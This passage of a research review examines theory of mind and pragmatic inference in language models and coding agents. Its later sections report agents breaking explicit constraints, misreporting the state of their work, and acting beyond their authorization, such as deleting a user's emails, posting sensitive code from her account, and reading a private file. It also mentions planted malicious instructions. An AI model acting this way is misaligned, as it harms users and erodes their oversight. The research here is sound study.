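Here r*ₜ is the reward that the best response would have earned in round *t*, and rₜ is the reward the player earned. In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had played the winning reply to each prediction, its regret would have been about 0.05 points per round. Its actual regret was 0.97, roughly the same as for random play.

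Riemer and colleagues then told a newer model, Llama-3 70B, what the opponent was about to play. Its regret was still 0.24. A simple learning program, which had to discover the opponent's habit and the payoffs for itself, had a regret of 0.08. Choosing paper when you know the opponent will play rock requires no theory of mind, so weak theory of mind can't explain all of this failure. The researchers suspect that the models have trouble reasoning over long records of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game about whether to cooperate, Llama-3 did much better when the researchers removed either the record or the payoff table from its prompt.

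A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. Its regret against the one-move opponent was only 0.07, but it predicted the opponent's moves correctly just 63.7% of the time. Together, its results and Llama-2's resemble a double dissociation between predicting and acting. But the reasoning model did badly when the opponent copied the player's previous move, so it did not adapt well to opponents in general.

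These models are old, and GPT-5 earned about as much as people in the inspection game, which also requires adapting to an opponent. The gap remains in some harder settings. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) placed two or more copies of a model in a simulated house. Each copy could enter only some rooms, knew different facts and could send few messages. In the hard half of the tasks, none of the seven models, including GPT-5.4, succeeded on all three attempts at any task, though they correctly answered an average of 45.0% of questions about what their partners knew. In one task, only one copy knew which table to use. It tried to message a partner it could not reach, then used its remaining message to send the other partner an irrelevant fact.

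However, the researchers generated the tasks largely from examples that leading models had failed, and relied on such examples more for the hard half. In the standard half, Gemini-Flash completed tasks in 42.5% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. The hard tasks show that models can correctly report what their partners know and still coordinate badly, but they don't show that models usually fail this way.

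### Planning to change a belief

The most demanding tests require a model to change what somebody believes. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game called MindGames, in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. The persuader knows all nine facts, and the target knows five. A persuader that reveals everything always loses. In one game, for example, the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development, which the target likes, and that C makes AI less safe. But if it also reveals the advantages of B, the target will choose B.

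In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and responded only to facts. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could see what the target knew and wanted, it won 65% of games, against 22% for people. When it had to find this out by asking, it won 6%, no better than chance, while people won 29%. The same team's earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), found a similar pattern with o1-preview. When o3 had to ask, it tended to reveal facts before it had found out what it needed to know. It asked fewer questions per game than people did (4.7 against 6.1) but revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5).

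The result changed when people played the target, following values that the researchers had assigned to them. In games where the persuader had to find out what the target wanted, o3 won 51% and human persuaders won 34%, a difference that was not statistically significant. o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game, and Moore and colleagues calculate that the facts it revealed would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Human targets often volunteered what they were looking for, and some may have gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose. Users could hide the same weakness in an assistant by volunteering information that it should have asked for.

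GPT-5 did much better in a test of planning without conversation. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models produce beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, a model could send both of them there, take Liam out, and then move Ava. The researchers also turned every task into a story with questions, so they could compare saying with doing on the same material. On the tasks that involved false beliefs, the success rates were:

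| | Answering the questions | Producing the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

The gap is wide for the first three models and absent for GPT-5, which also beat the human participants. GPT-5's failures on the two versions were only weakly related. It produced the right beliefs in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and in 73% of those whose questions it had answered incorrectly. Testing what such a model can say therefore poorly predicts which tasks it will get right. But the characters in this test were easier to direct and model than users are, because they went wherever the model sent them and believed whatever they had last seen.

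### Social understanding, memory or strategy?

Moore and colleagues concede that o3's failures might come from limited working memory or poor multi-step planning. Much of the other evidence is also open to explanations like these. Llama-3 made mistakes even when it knew its opponent's next move. *EnactToM* requires agents to plan who should pass which message to whom. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), a test of models that accept images, one apparent failure to act on a belief was a spatial error. The model stated where it believed a treasure was, then moved the wrong way because it had confused its own orientation with the room's.

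The strongest reply comes from experiments that told models what others knew or wanted. Ackerman's more capable models acted almost perfectly on True vs False Belief once they were given a list of the relevant mental states, and o3 beat people once it was shown what the target knew and wanted. These models evidently knew enough strategy to play well. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could complete when every agent knew everything, so their models' failures are at least partly related to differences in what the agents know.

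But supplying the mental states also spares the model work that isn't social. With Ackerman's list, the model doesn't have to follow objects from one container to another, and o3 no longer had to plan a series of questions. A better control would require the same work without involving other minds. For instance, a notice on the wall could state what the bag contains, and the player could give up half a point to correct it. If models wasted as many half points on accurate notices as on teammates who already knew the contents, their problem would not be specific to minds. None of these studies included such a control. Sahin and colleagues found that models use many of the same attention heads for beliefs, photographs and copied lists, which suggests that the results for notices and teammates would be similar.

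*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) partly separates these explanations. It scores a model separately on the state of the world, who has access to which facts, what each person believes, what to decide and how to carry out the decision. It also supplies personal evidence or correct beliefs as controls. In one example, the best schedule for someone who doesn't know that a time slot is blocked is impossible for someone who does. A model that failed only without the correct beliefs would have trouble inferring them, while one that failed even with them would have trouble using them.

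The remedy depends on the cause of these failures. A written list of who knows what would help an agent that had lost track of that information, but it could not correct a wrong idea of what the user wants. Ackerman's game and the task by Slater and colleagues test only knowledge and belief. MindGames is closer to an ordinary request because the persuader has to find out what the target wants. The o3 model was much worse at finding this out than at using the information once it had it.

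## Does social understanding rise with reasoning ability?

Many of the failures described so far belong to older or weaker models. In the inspection game, GPT-4.1 earned much less than people did, while GPT-5 earned about as much as people. In Ackerman's game, the best models were nearly perfect with thinking switched on. So perhaps weak theory of mind will disappear by itself as models improve. The argument is that working out what somebody believes or wants is a reasoning problem, and models are getting better at reasoning very quickly.

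Thinking greatly improves models' answers to problems in mathematics and programming. If social inference is the same sort of problem, thinking should improve it too.

### Models with and without thinking

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four that answer directly, on three tests. HiToM covers beliefs nested up to four deep, in stories where people move objects and sometimes lie about it. ToMATO covers the mental states of characters in conversations that language models acted out. ToMBench covers beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and knowledge in short scenes. Each cell of the table gives the direct-answer model's score, then its reasoning counterpart's.

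| | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7%, 54.7% | 82.2%, 79.2% | 79.7%, 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

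The reasoning models did better in every comparison on ToMBench and worse in every comparison on ToMATO. On HiToM they did better in two comparisons and worse in three. Only the Qwen3 rows compare a model with itself, so the gaps in the other rows may also reflect differences in training or size.

On HiToM, more thinking sometimes lowered accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort setting, and o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest level to 69.3% at the highest. On the other two tests, the setting made almost no difference. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM also clustered among its longest answers, around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. That alone doesn't show that long thinking causes errors, because hard questions lead to both long answers and errors. So Gong and colleagues stopped the thinking after a fixed number of tokens and made the model answer. Stopping Qwen3-8B after 1,500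 tokens raised its HiToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score with thinking off.

Gong and colleagues explain this by saying that reasoning about minds, unlike formal reasoning such as a long calculation, has few intermediate results that a model can check. A model that keeps reasoning may therefore replace a correct first answer with a wrong one.

The limit on output length could also explain these results. The researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 characters of English, wherever a model allowed it. R1's errors peak at about the point where its answers would have been cut off. Higher effort would make a model reach the limit more often, and forcing an answer at 1,500 tokens would help only because the model then gave one.

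The researchers also found that multiple-choice options hurt the reasoning models. Without HiToM's fifteen answer options, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and that of Qwen3-8B with thinking from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B without thinking fell slightly. The reasoning models followed the story step by step when they had no options, but otherwise they often went down the list looking for reasons to favour one, which Gong and colleagues call an option-matching shortcut, though going through fifteen options also uses up tokens. Users don't usually supply a list of possible intentions, so this particular weakness may matter little in practice.

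HiToM is also a poor test. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains every question twice, and that for 138 of its 600 questions the two copies have different official answers. This affects 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions, so a model that answers both copies the same way cannot score above 77% on them. The output limit is less likely to explain the ToMATO results, but the reasoning models lost by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points on that test. All nine models are also now old. The study is good evidence that thinking did not reliably help these models with social questions, but much weaker evidence that it harmed them.

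The way a model reasons may matter more than how long it reasons. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* contrasts Gong and colleagues' results with those of thought-tracing, a method in which a model forms and weighs explicit hypotheses about what a character believes. Models using thought-tracing outperformed o1 and R1 on several theory-of-mind tests while writing less.

### How thinking changes the reading of "some"

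In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 open and seven closed models. They isolated the effect of thinking by keeping each model's parameters fixed and changing only how much it thought.

They studied scalar implicatures, in which a speaker's choice of a weak word suggests that a stronger one would be false. "Some students passed" is literally true even if all passed, but listeners usually conclude that not all did, because a speaker who knew that all had passed would have said so. Similarly, "or" usually suggests "not both".

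Linguists disagree about how people make this inference. On one account, it takes effort, so people should make it more often when they think more. Adults object less often to "Some elephants are mammals" when they are short of time, which fits this account, though some researchers dispute the evidence. On a rival account, people make the inference by default and cancel it if the context or a check of the literal meaning counts against it, so more thinking could remove it.

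In a typical question, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model has to say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes that not all boys play. "Yes" is the pragmatic reading and "no" is the literal one. If R is the percentage of answers that give the pragmatic reading, the effect of thinking is

ΔR = R(unrestricted thinking) − R(thinking off)

For models whose thinking cannot be switched off, the researchers compared high effort with low effort, or used an empty thinking section as the baseline. The table shows the change in percentage points for some of the models, and an asterisk marks statistically significant changes. The last column shows the change in accuracy on indirect answers, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?"

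| | "Some" | "Or" | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2* | −36.4* | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3* | −46.5* | +2.5 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6* | −18.8* | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.5 | −20.0* | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9* | +1.9 | +10.0* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2* | +10.6 | +2.5 |

Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models read "some", "or" or both significantly more literally. Four models became less literal, one became more literal in only one answer format, and five showed no significant change. Kou and colleagues also tested the idea that larger models would become pragmatic and found no support for it. Qwen3-32B became more literal than Qwen3-8B.

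By contrast, thinking helped with inferences that depend on context. In one set of questions, someone who is thinking of changing jobs is asked "Do you want a new challenge?" and replies that they have been bored at work. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy in interpreting such replies by 17.5 points, and none of the 14 models tested on this set got significantly worse. Qwen3-8B also improved by 10.7 points on figurative language.

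The exceptions in the table may partly reflect the yes/no format. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4 only with yes/no questions. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether "not all boys play" must be true, may be true or must be false if some boys play. In that format, thinking made Sonnet's reading of "some" 5.1 points more literal. Much of its apparent gain on the yes/no questions came from a greater tendency to say yes. With thinking, it said yes more often even when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence, and it said no less often when they reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer.

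Such a tendency can't explain GPT-5's result, because GPT-5 also said yes more often with more effort, which should have made it look more pragmatic. The wording did matter for Qwen3-8B, because when "no" was the pragmatic answer, thinking raised its pragmatic readings by 22.7 points from almost zero. Qwen3-8B still showed a clear drop in the second format, but there the question is what follows from a sentence, which invites a strictly logical answer. So the direction of the effect is fairly consistent across open models, but its size depends a good deal on how researchers ask the question.

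### Inside the reasoning

To find out when a model's reading of "some" changes, Kou and colleagues cut off its thinking at up to eight points, from the start to 2,048 tokens, and made it answer from what it had written so far. With no thinking, Qwen3-8B read "some" pragmatically 35.8% of the time. This rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens and fell to 1.1% by the end. Qwen3-32B showed the fall without the early rise.

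In 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning texts, cutting the text short at an early point produced the pragmatic reading at least once, although the final answer was literal. Each text was cut at several points, so some of these cases will be due to chance. The averages are more convincing, and they fit the account in which a listener makes the inference by default and then cancels it. They don't show what the model represented internally, since cutting a text short also changes the model's input.

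Qwen3.5-9B read "some" pragmatically 39.7% of the time without thinking and 1.3% with thinking. In a preliminary experiment, researchers began the model's thinking with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, and the figure rose to 44.9%. A sentence of the same length about careful, step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 11.5%. The model could evidently still make the inference, but its thinking focused on something else when it wasn't directed to the speaker's intent.

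Evidence from OLMo-3, whose developers publish versions from successive stages of training, doesn't support the idea that training on mathematics teaches models to read words as a logician would. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone left the model's reading of "some" almost unchanged, at 75.6% pragmatic before and 78.2% after. Training it to imitate written reasoning lowered the figure to 39.7%. The model gave these answers without thinking, so the scores reflect its default reading.

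### Whether the literal reading is a mistake

Suppose a teacher who has marked every exam says that some students passed. The listener can conclude that some failed. If the teacher has marked only three exams, "some" is the most the teacher could honestly say, and the listener should conclude nothing about the rest. The right reading depends on what the speaker knows, so a model that always reads "some" as "not all" has no better theory of mind than one that never does.

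Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios that vary the speaker's knowledge in this way. A panel of at least five annotators judged 24 of them, and found "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked every case and acceptable whenever the speaker had not. Most models' readings changed little between the two kinds of scenario. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's differed by only 4.2 points. Those of the open model gpt-oss-120b differed by 84.0 points at low effort, but only 62.5 at high effort. The evidence for this trend with effort comes from that model alone. These results are more worrying than the literal readings themselves, because they concern whether the model takes account of the speaker at all.

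Speakers can also cancel an implicature themselves, for example by adding "in fact, they all did". Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, collected 271 implicatures with matching cancellations. Kou and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on them:

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising scalar implicatures | 100.0% | 65.2% |
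| Recognising their cancellation | 46.4% | 94.2% |
| Recognising naturally occurring implicatures | 36.0% | 38.7% |
| Recognising their cancellation | 76.0% | 85.3% |

On scalar implicatures, thinking mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Without thinking, the model found every implicature but missed more than half of the cases where an implicature was cancelled. Thinking let it catch nearly all the cancellations, but it then missed a third of the implicatures. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort produced a similar trade-off between accuracy on false beliefs and on true beliefs. Thinking barely improved recognition of implicatures from natural language, which people understand readily.

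Kou and colleagues did not test instructions, but they remark that an assistant with thinking on is more likely to treat "some of the tests failed" as allowing that all of them failed. That reading could be useful if it led a coding agent to run the rest of the tests. It would be dangerous if a user asked an agent to delete some of the old backups, since a purely literal reading permits deleting them all. No experiment here shows an agent making that mistake. The mixed results on context-driven inference matter more for agents, because most of what users leave unsaid depends on the situation rather than on the logic of "some" and "or". Qwen3-8B improved at working out whether an indirect reply meant yes or no, but hardly improved at recognising what people imply in naturally occurring text.

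### Robustness and deeper nesting

De Haan and colleagues view thinking more favourably. On their altered false-belief stories, Claude scored 10 points out of 14 with thinking and 7 without. On true-or-false questions about who thought what, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without. On stories about jokes, white lies and bluffs, thinking made no overall difference. They also cite results from FANToM, a test that gives credit only if a model answers every question in a set correctly. On that test, o1-preview scored 44.4% and GPT-4o scored 11.1%.

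De Haan and colleagues conclude that thinking helps models arrive more reliably at answers they could already have reached, but doesn't give them a new kind of social reasoning. Claude's mistake about the mislabelled shoe box fits this conclusion, since Claude corrected itself as soon as the researchers asked why. So do the stories about transparent containers and objects in plain view, on which Claude scored zero with thinking on or off. The experiments can't settle what reasoning training contributed, because the samples were small and Claude had already had that training even when thinking was off.

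You et al. report results for late-2026 models on a stricter test of nested beliefs. Their example is the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four people watched the cake's last move together, their beliefs all come from that one event, and the question can be answered without tracking four perspectives.

They therefore count how many distinct events a question depends on. They find the latest event that settles each belief in the chain: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. The number of different events is the question's effective order. Only 2.5% of HiToM's fourth-order questions have an effective order of four. No statement had an effective order above three in the test on which Winnie Street and colleagues had found GPT-4 at adult level. High scores on deeply nested questions were therefore much weaker evidence than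 they seemed.

You and colleagues then wrote stories in which every belief in the chain depends on a different event. Answering directly, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones. GPT-6 Sol did best, with 92.0% and 32.5%. With thinking on, the four models averaged 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth. Only the direct-answer test included stories in dialogue form, but this small difference can hardly explain such a large gain. These results don't show the harm from extra thinking that Gong and colleagues reported.

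The effect of answer options also differed between models. Answering directly, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.0% without options and 92.4% with seven to choose from. GPT-6 Sol's score hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36.2% to 30.0%. The low scores without options may therefore reflect the answer format as much as how well a model follows beliefs.

Much of the remaining difficulty is in keeping track of the nested beliefs. When the models only had to record who saw what and who knew that they had seen it, and an ordinary program worked out the nested beliefs from that record, average accuracy with thinking on rose to 83.2% on fourth-order questions. People find these questions very hard too. Twenty participants, who could not reread the stories, answered 6.7% of them correctly. A model that fails these questions is no worse at them than its users, who rarely need an assistant to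 follow beliefs nested four deep.

### Beliefs and wants

General ability seems to help models less with understanding what someone wants than with understanding what someone believes. In Gong and colleagues' five comparisons on ToMBench, the reasoning models gained an average of 6.3 points on questions about beliefs and nothing on questions about desires. The highest score on desires was 68.9%, reached by both o3 and the far weaker Qwen3-32B with thinking off.

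The results that de Haan and colleagues take from another team point the same way. One of the tests, MMToM-QA, asks separately about the beliefs and the goals of a person in a household:

| | Beliefs | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | 39.8% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 71.6% | 37.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 97.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.5% | 24.5% |

With higher reasoning effort, o3-mini got almost all the questions about beliefs right but still got most of the questions about goals wrong. Its performance on goals did improve, but more slowly, and those questions may simply be harder. The researchers also replaced the names of objects with letters, which removes clues about what a person would plausibly want. Many ToMBench questions have several reasonable answers, but the options include only one or two of them. On ToMATO, the reasoning models did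 worse on both beliefs and intentions. Some evidence therefore suggests that models' understanding of wants lags behind their understanding of beliefs, but it comes from old models and imperfect tests.

Comparisons across models suggest a similar unevenness. *SocialGym* (2026) rates ten models on how well they play social games. Their ratings, both overall and in games where players hide their roles, correlated strongly with their scores on general reasoning and theory-of-mind tests (0.75 to 0.90), but much less with their scores on privacy tests (0.09 to 0.32). Respecting privacy requires judging what people would want to keep to themselves, as well as what they know. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only ten models. In *PerSo* (2026), which tests social intelligence in persuasion, models that did better on a cognitive task usually also did better on a behavioural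 one. But the gains from model size differed between the tasks, and some model variants ranked differently on the two.

Models can improve at social reasoning without getting larger. *Social-R1* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for following the stages of human social inference as well as for its answer. Smaller models trained this way matched or beat much larger ones across eight evaluations. Larger models might have caught up without such training, but the result does mean that social skill depends on what developers reward.

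The argument from scale is therefore convincing for some inferences and weak for others. Models have become much better at following who saw what and who knows what, and a developer can generate as many stories as it needs in which the answers to such questions are certain. Reliable answers to whether a particular user would mind losing last month's backup are much harder to generate. Unless its developer finds a way to train for this second kind of question, a model could become excellent at the first kind and improve only slowly at the second.

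## Do AI agents misread their users in practical work?

In several tests published in 2026, agents did a job well when given full instructions but much worse when they had to infer part of it. Agents also took actions their users had not permitted, and guessed which file or server a user meant when they could have asked. Most of this evidence comes from software work, where many users publish records of their sessions.

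### How complete are real instructions?

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which people used coding agents on public software projects. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it or objected to its work on 50.2% of their prompts, while Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. Many of the objections were bug reports, which need not involve any misunderstanding. A language model also rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. The users had chosen to log their sessions publicly, so they may not be typical.

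Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, asked annotators whether the user's first instruction in 100 randomly chosen sessions from this set covered everything the task turned out to need. In 56% of the sessions it did not, and the user added requirements later. The annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful added requirements before the user stated them, and could have learned the rest only from the user. The agent could not have inferred all of that 52% at the start, because some of the evidence, such as error messages, appeared only during the session. The annotators had also read the user's later messages, which may have made the requirements seem more obvious than they were.

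In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. They used GPT-5.4 to find the episodes, discard poorly supported ones and assign each of the remaining 16,118 to one or more types.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
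| Acted on a wrong interpretation of the request | 27.0% |
| Misreported the state of its work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the fault | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |

In 44.1% of the misinterpretations, the developer's prompt left out something important, and the agent filled the gap with something plausible. One developer wanted a long list split into pages, but the agent built a list that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. Agents also sometimes took a question about the code as permission to change it. In 39.3% of the episodes in which an agent did more than the developer asked, it had also misread the request.

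The most common problem is that agents don't follow explicit instructions. For instance, agents kept asking for confirmation after developers told them to stop. Following such an instruction doesn't require a sophisticated model of the user or much inference about unstated wishes.

In most episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. In 11 of them, an agent did damage that was hard to reverse, usually by crossing an explicit limit on what it could do, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. But Tang and colleagues could count only the misreadings that developers noticed and complained about, so their data leave out the unnoticed ones, which ordinary engineering is least likely to catch.

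The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank as a share of the total, while broken constraints and false reports grew. The share of misinterpretations showed no significant trend among either code-editor agents or command-line agents. Misreadings therefore seem to have become rarer about as fast as problems in general, which is some evidence against the worry that models improve at the work but not at understanding the request. The evidence is weak because the users, tools and tasks all changed during this period.

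### When the user is mistaken about the job

Records of real sessions seldom show what an agent could have known. Liu and colleagues therefore built TiGanEval, a set of 64 tasks in which the user's understanding of the job is incomplete or wrong but the project contains the missing information. In their main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and its owner tells an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's request logs show that when a payment times out, the customer has usually paid already and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that builds exactly what the owner asked for will charge customers twice.

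The stated requirements are what the user asks for in the instruction, in this case a second attempt at payment. The true requirements are what the finished work has to satisfy, including charging each order exactly once. The inferred requirements are the agent's current estimate of the true ones, which it can improve by reading the project's files, running experiments or asking the user.

Like Sally, the shop's owner has a false belief. The owner hasn't seen that the first payment went through, and so asks for a second one. An agent that has read the logs knows that the first payment succeeded, and it should notice that the instruction makes sense only if that payment failed, as the owner believes.

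Each task has five true requirements, fixed before the agent starts. The user's first instruction covers none of them in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent can submit its work up to four times. If a submission fails, another language model plays the user. It describes one consequence that a real user might notice, such as a customer who paid twice, and gives a new instruction. It never sees the list of requirements. For comparison, the same agent also gets one attempt at every task with an instruction that states all five requirements.

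A piece of work *x* succeeds only if it meets every requirement:

U(x) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × r₃(x) × r₄(x) × r₅(x)

Each *r* is 1 if the work meets that requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which eight leading models succeeded.

| | Full instruction | Partial instruction, first attempt | Partial instruction, up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 |
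| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 |

On the first attempt, the models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. Since each model did the same tasks with both instructions, lack of programming skill explains little of this drop. Four smaller models did badly even with the full instruction, so their results are little evidence of how well they infer requirements.

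All-or-nothing scoring makes the loss look larger than scoring each requirement separately would. Suppose an agent meets each of five requirements independently, 90% of the time with a full instruction and 60% of the time with a partial one. Its success rate would fall by 51 points, from 59% (0.9⁵) to 8% (0.6⁵), although it met only 30 points fewer of the requirements. The eight models' scores for individual requirements fell by 23 to 43 points, which is still a large loss, but the models did infer a good deal. MiMo-v2.6-Pro met 69.4% of the requirements on its first attempt, even though the instructions never covered more than two in five.

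Complaints from the simulated user often failed to get a missed requirement met. After the user described the consequence of missing it, the eight models met the requirement in the next attempt in 45% of cases, only in the attempt after that in 15%, and in neither in 40%. They met 84% of the requirements in that last group when the full instruction stated them. Most often, the agent fixed the incident the user had complained about but still violated the underlying rule. An owner who reports that one customer paid twice presumably wants no customer to pay twice, so the agent seems to have taken the complaint too literally.

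Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed runs and gave each one a main cause. In 72 of them, the agent had handled evidence about the requirements badly:

- In 25, it made up its own rule in place of one that the project documented, and kept to it over several attempts.
- In 21, it ran a test that displayed the violation, and never corrected it.
- In 11, it fixed the reported incident but not the underlying rule.
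- In 10, it built what the user wrongly believed to be right, although the records contradicted the user.
- In 5, it never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter.

In another 24 runs the agent broke down, for example by repeating the same action until its budget ran out, and in the remaining 4 it ruined something that had worked.

This breakdown raises doubts about whether TiGanEval measures theory of mind. The user has a false belief, but an agent can pass without representing it. The agent only has to find out what a working payment system needs, and any reasonable owner of the project would share the requirements being tested. An engineer who always read the logs and never charged anyone twice would do very well without thinking about the owner's state of mind. Only the 10 runs in which the agent followed the user's mistaken belief against the records resemble a failed false-belief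 task, and even there the agent may have trusted its user too much. An agent that ignores the result of its own test has trouble using evidence in general, not only evidence about what its user believes.

The benchmark is closer to a test of pragmatic inference. Just as Grice's motorist assumed that the passer-by was trying to help, an agent has to assume that "pay again" is meant to complete orders and that charging customers twice would defeat that purpose. On their first attempt with a partial instruction, the models reached 56% to 81% of their full-instruction scores on the 40 programming tasks, but only 30% to 66% on the 24 research tasks. In programming, a missed requirement often shows up when the agent runs the code. Missing a research requirement, such as a control condition, usually causes no error, so the agent has to find the requirement by reading the records. Liu and colleagues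 give no scores for human engineers on these tasks, so it is hard to judge how much of the gap a good colleague would have closed.

### When the agent does more than the user permitted

An agent in the payment example should do more than its instruction literally requires, but in other situations that would be a mistake. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily checks and finds that the archived threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were promotions. She has lost nothing she needed, but the agent made a decision she had kept for herself.

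The agent went beyond its authorization scope, the set of actions that the user's instruction permits. It may have judged correctly which emails Emily would want to get rid of. An agent can correctly infer what someone wants while misjudging what they permit.

To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases from news reports, online forums, research papers and other sources. They turned these into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the harm involved and the pressure on the agent. For each task, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions the instruction did not permit. In one task, the user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and look for help on a forum, which does not permit the agent to post from the user's account. One agent posted a reply containing sensitive code, then reported the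 correct fix to the user. A test that checked only the fix would have counted this as a success.

The software didn't block any actions, so only the agent's own judgement stopped it from going too far. Every task could be finished in a permitted way, and the agent could consult a simulated user who answered questions but didn't volunteer where the limits were. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, for a total of 6,864 runs.

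Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Among runs that completed the task, 19.1% also contained an unauthorized action. Some agents overstepped and still failed the task. For example, when a user asked for a sales target that was somewhere in the agent's workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file, and ran out of steps without answering.

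Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and added pressures that might lead them to do so again. Ordinary requests are probably less risky, so they go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. However, their count misses any unauthorized actions that weren't listed in advance for each task. The one-in-five figure is most useful for comparing conditions.

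The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). For individual combinations of model and harness, it rose or fell by up to about six points, but none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Thinking greatly improves models' answers about who believes what, so more effort should have helped if respecting a user's limits were the same kind of problem. But even low effort may have been enough for agents to recognise most limits, in which case the variation was in whether they respected them.

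The researchers also compared 87 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, malicious text in the agent's environment contained an instruction to take the forbidden action or a false account of what the user permitted. In the other, the pressure came from an ordinary feature of the instruction or the environment. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious pressure. Developers train models to resist planted instructions, which may explain the difference. Ordinary pressure contains nothing suspicious for a model to recognise, so the model has to work out for itself that the user did not agree to the action.

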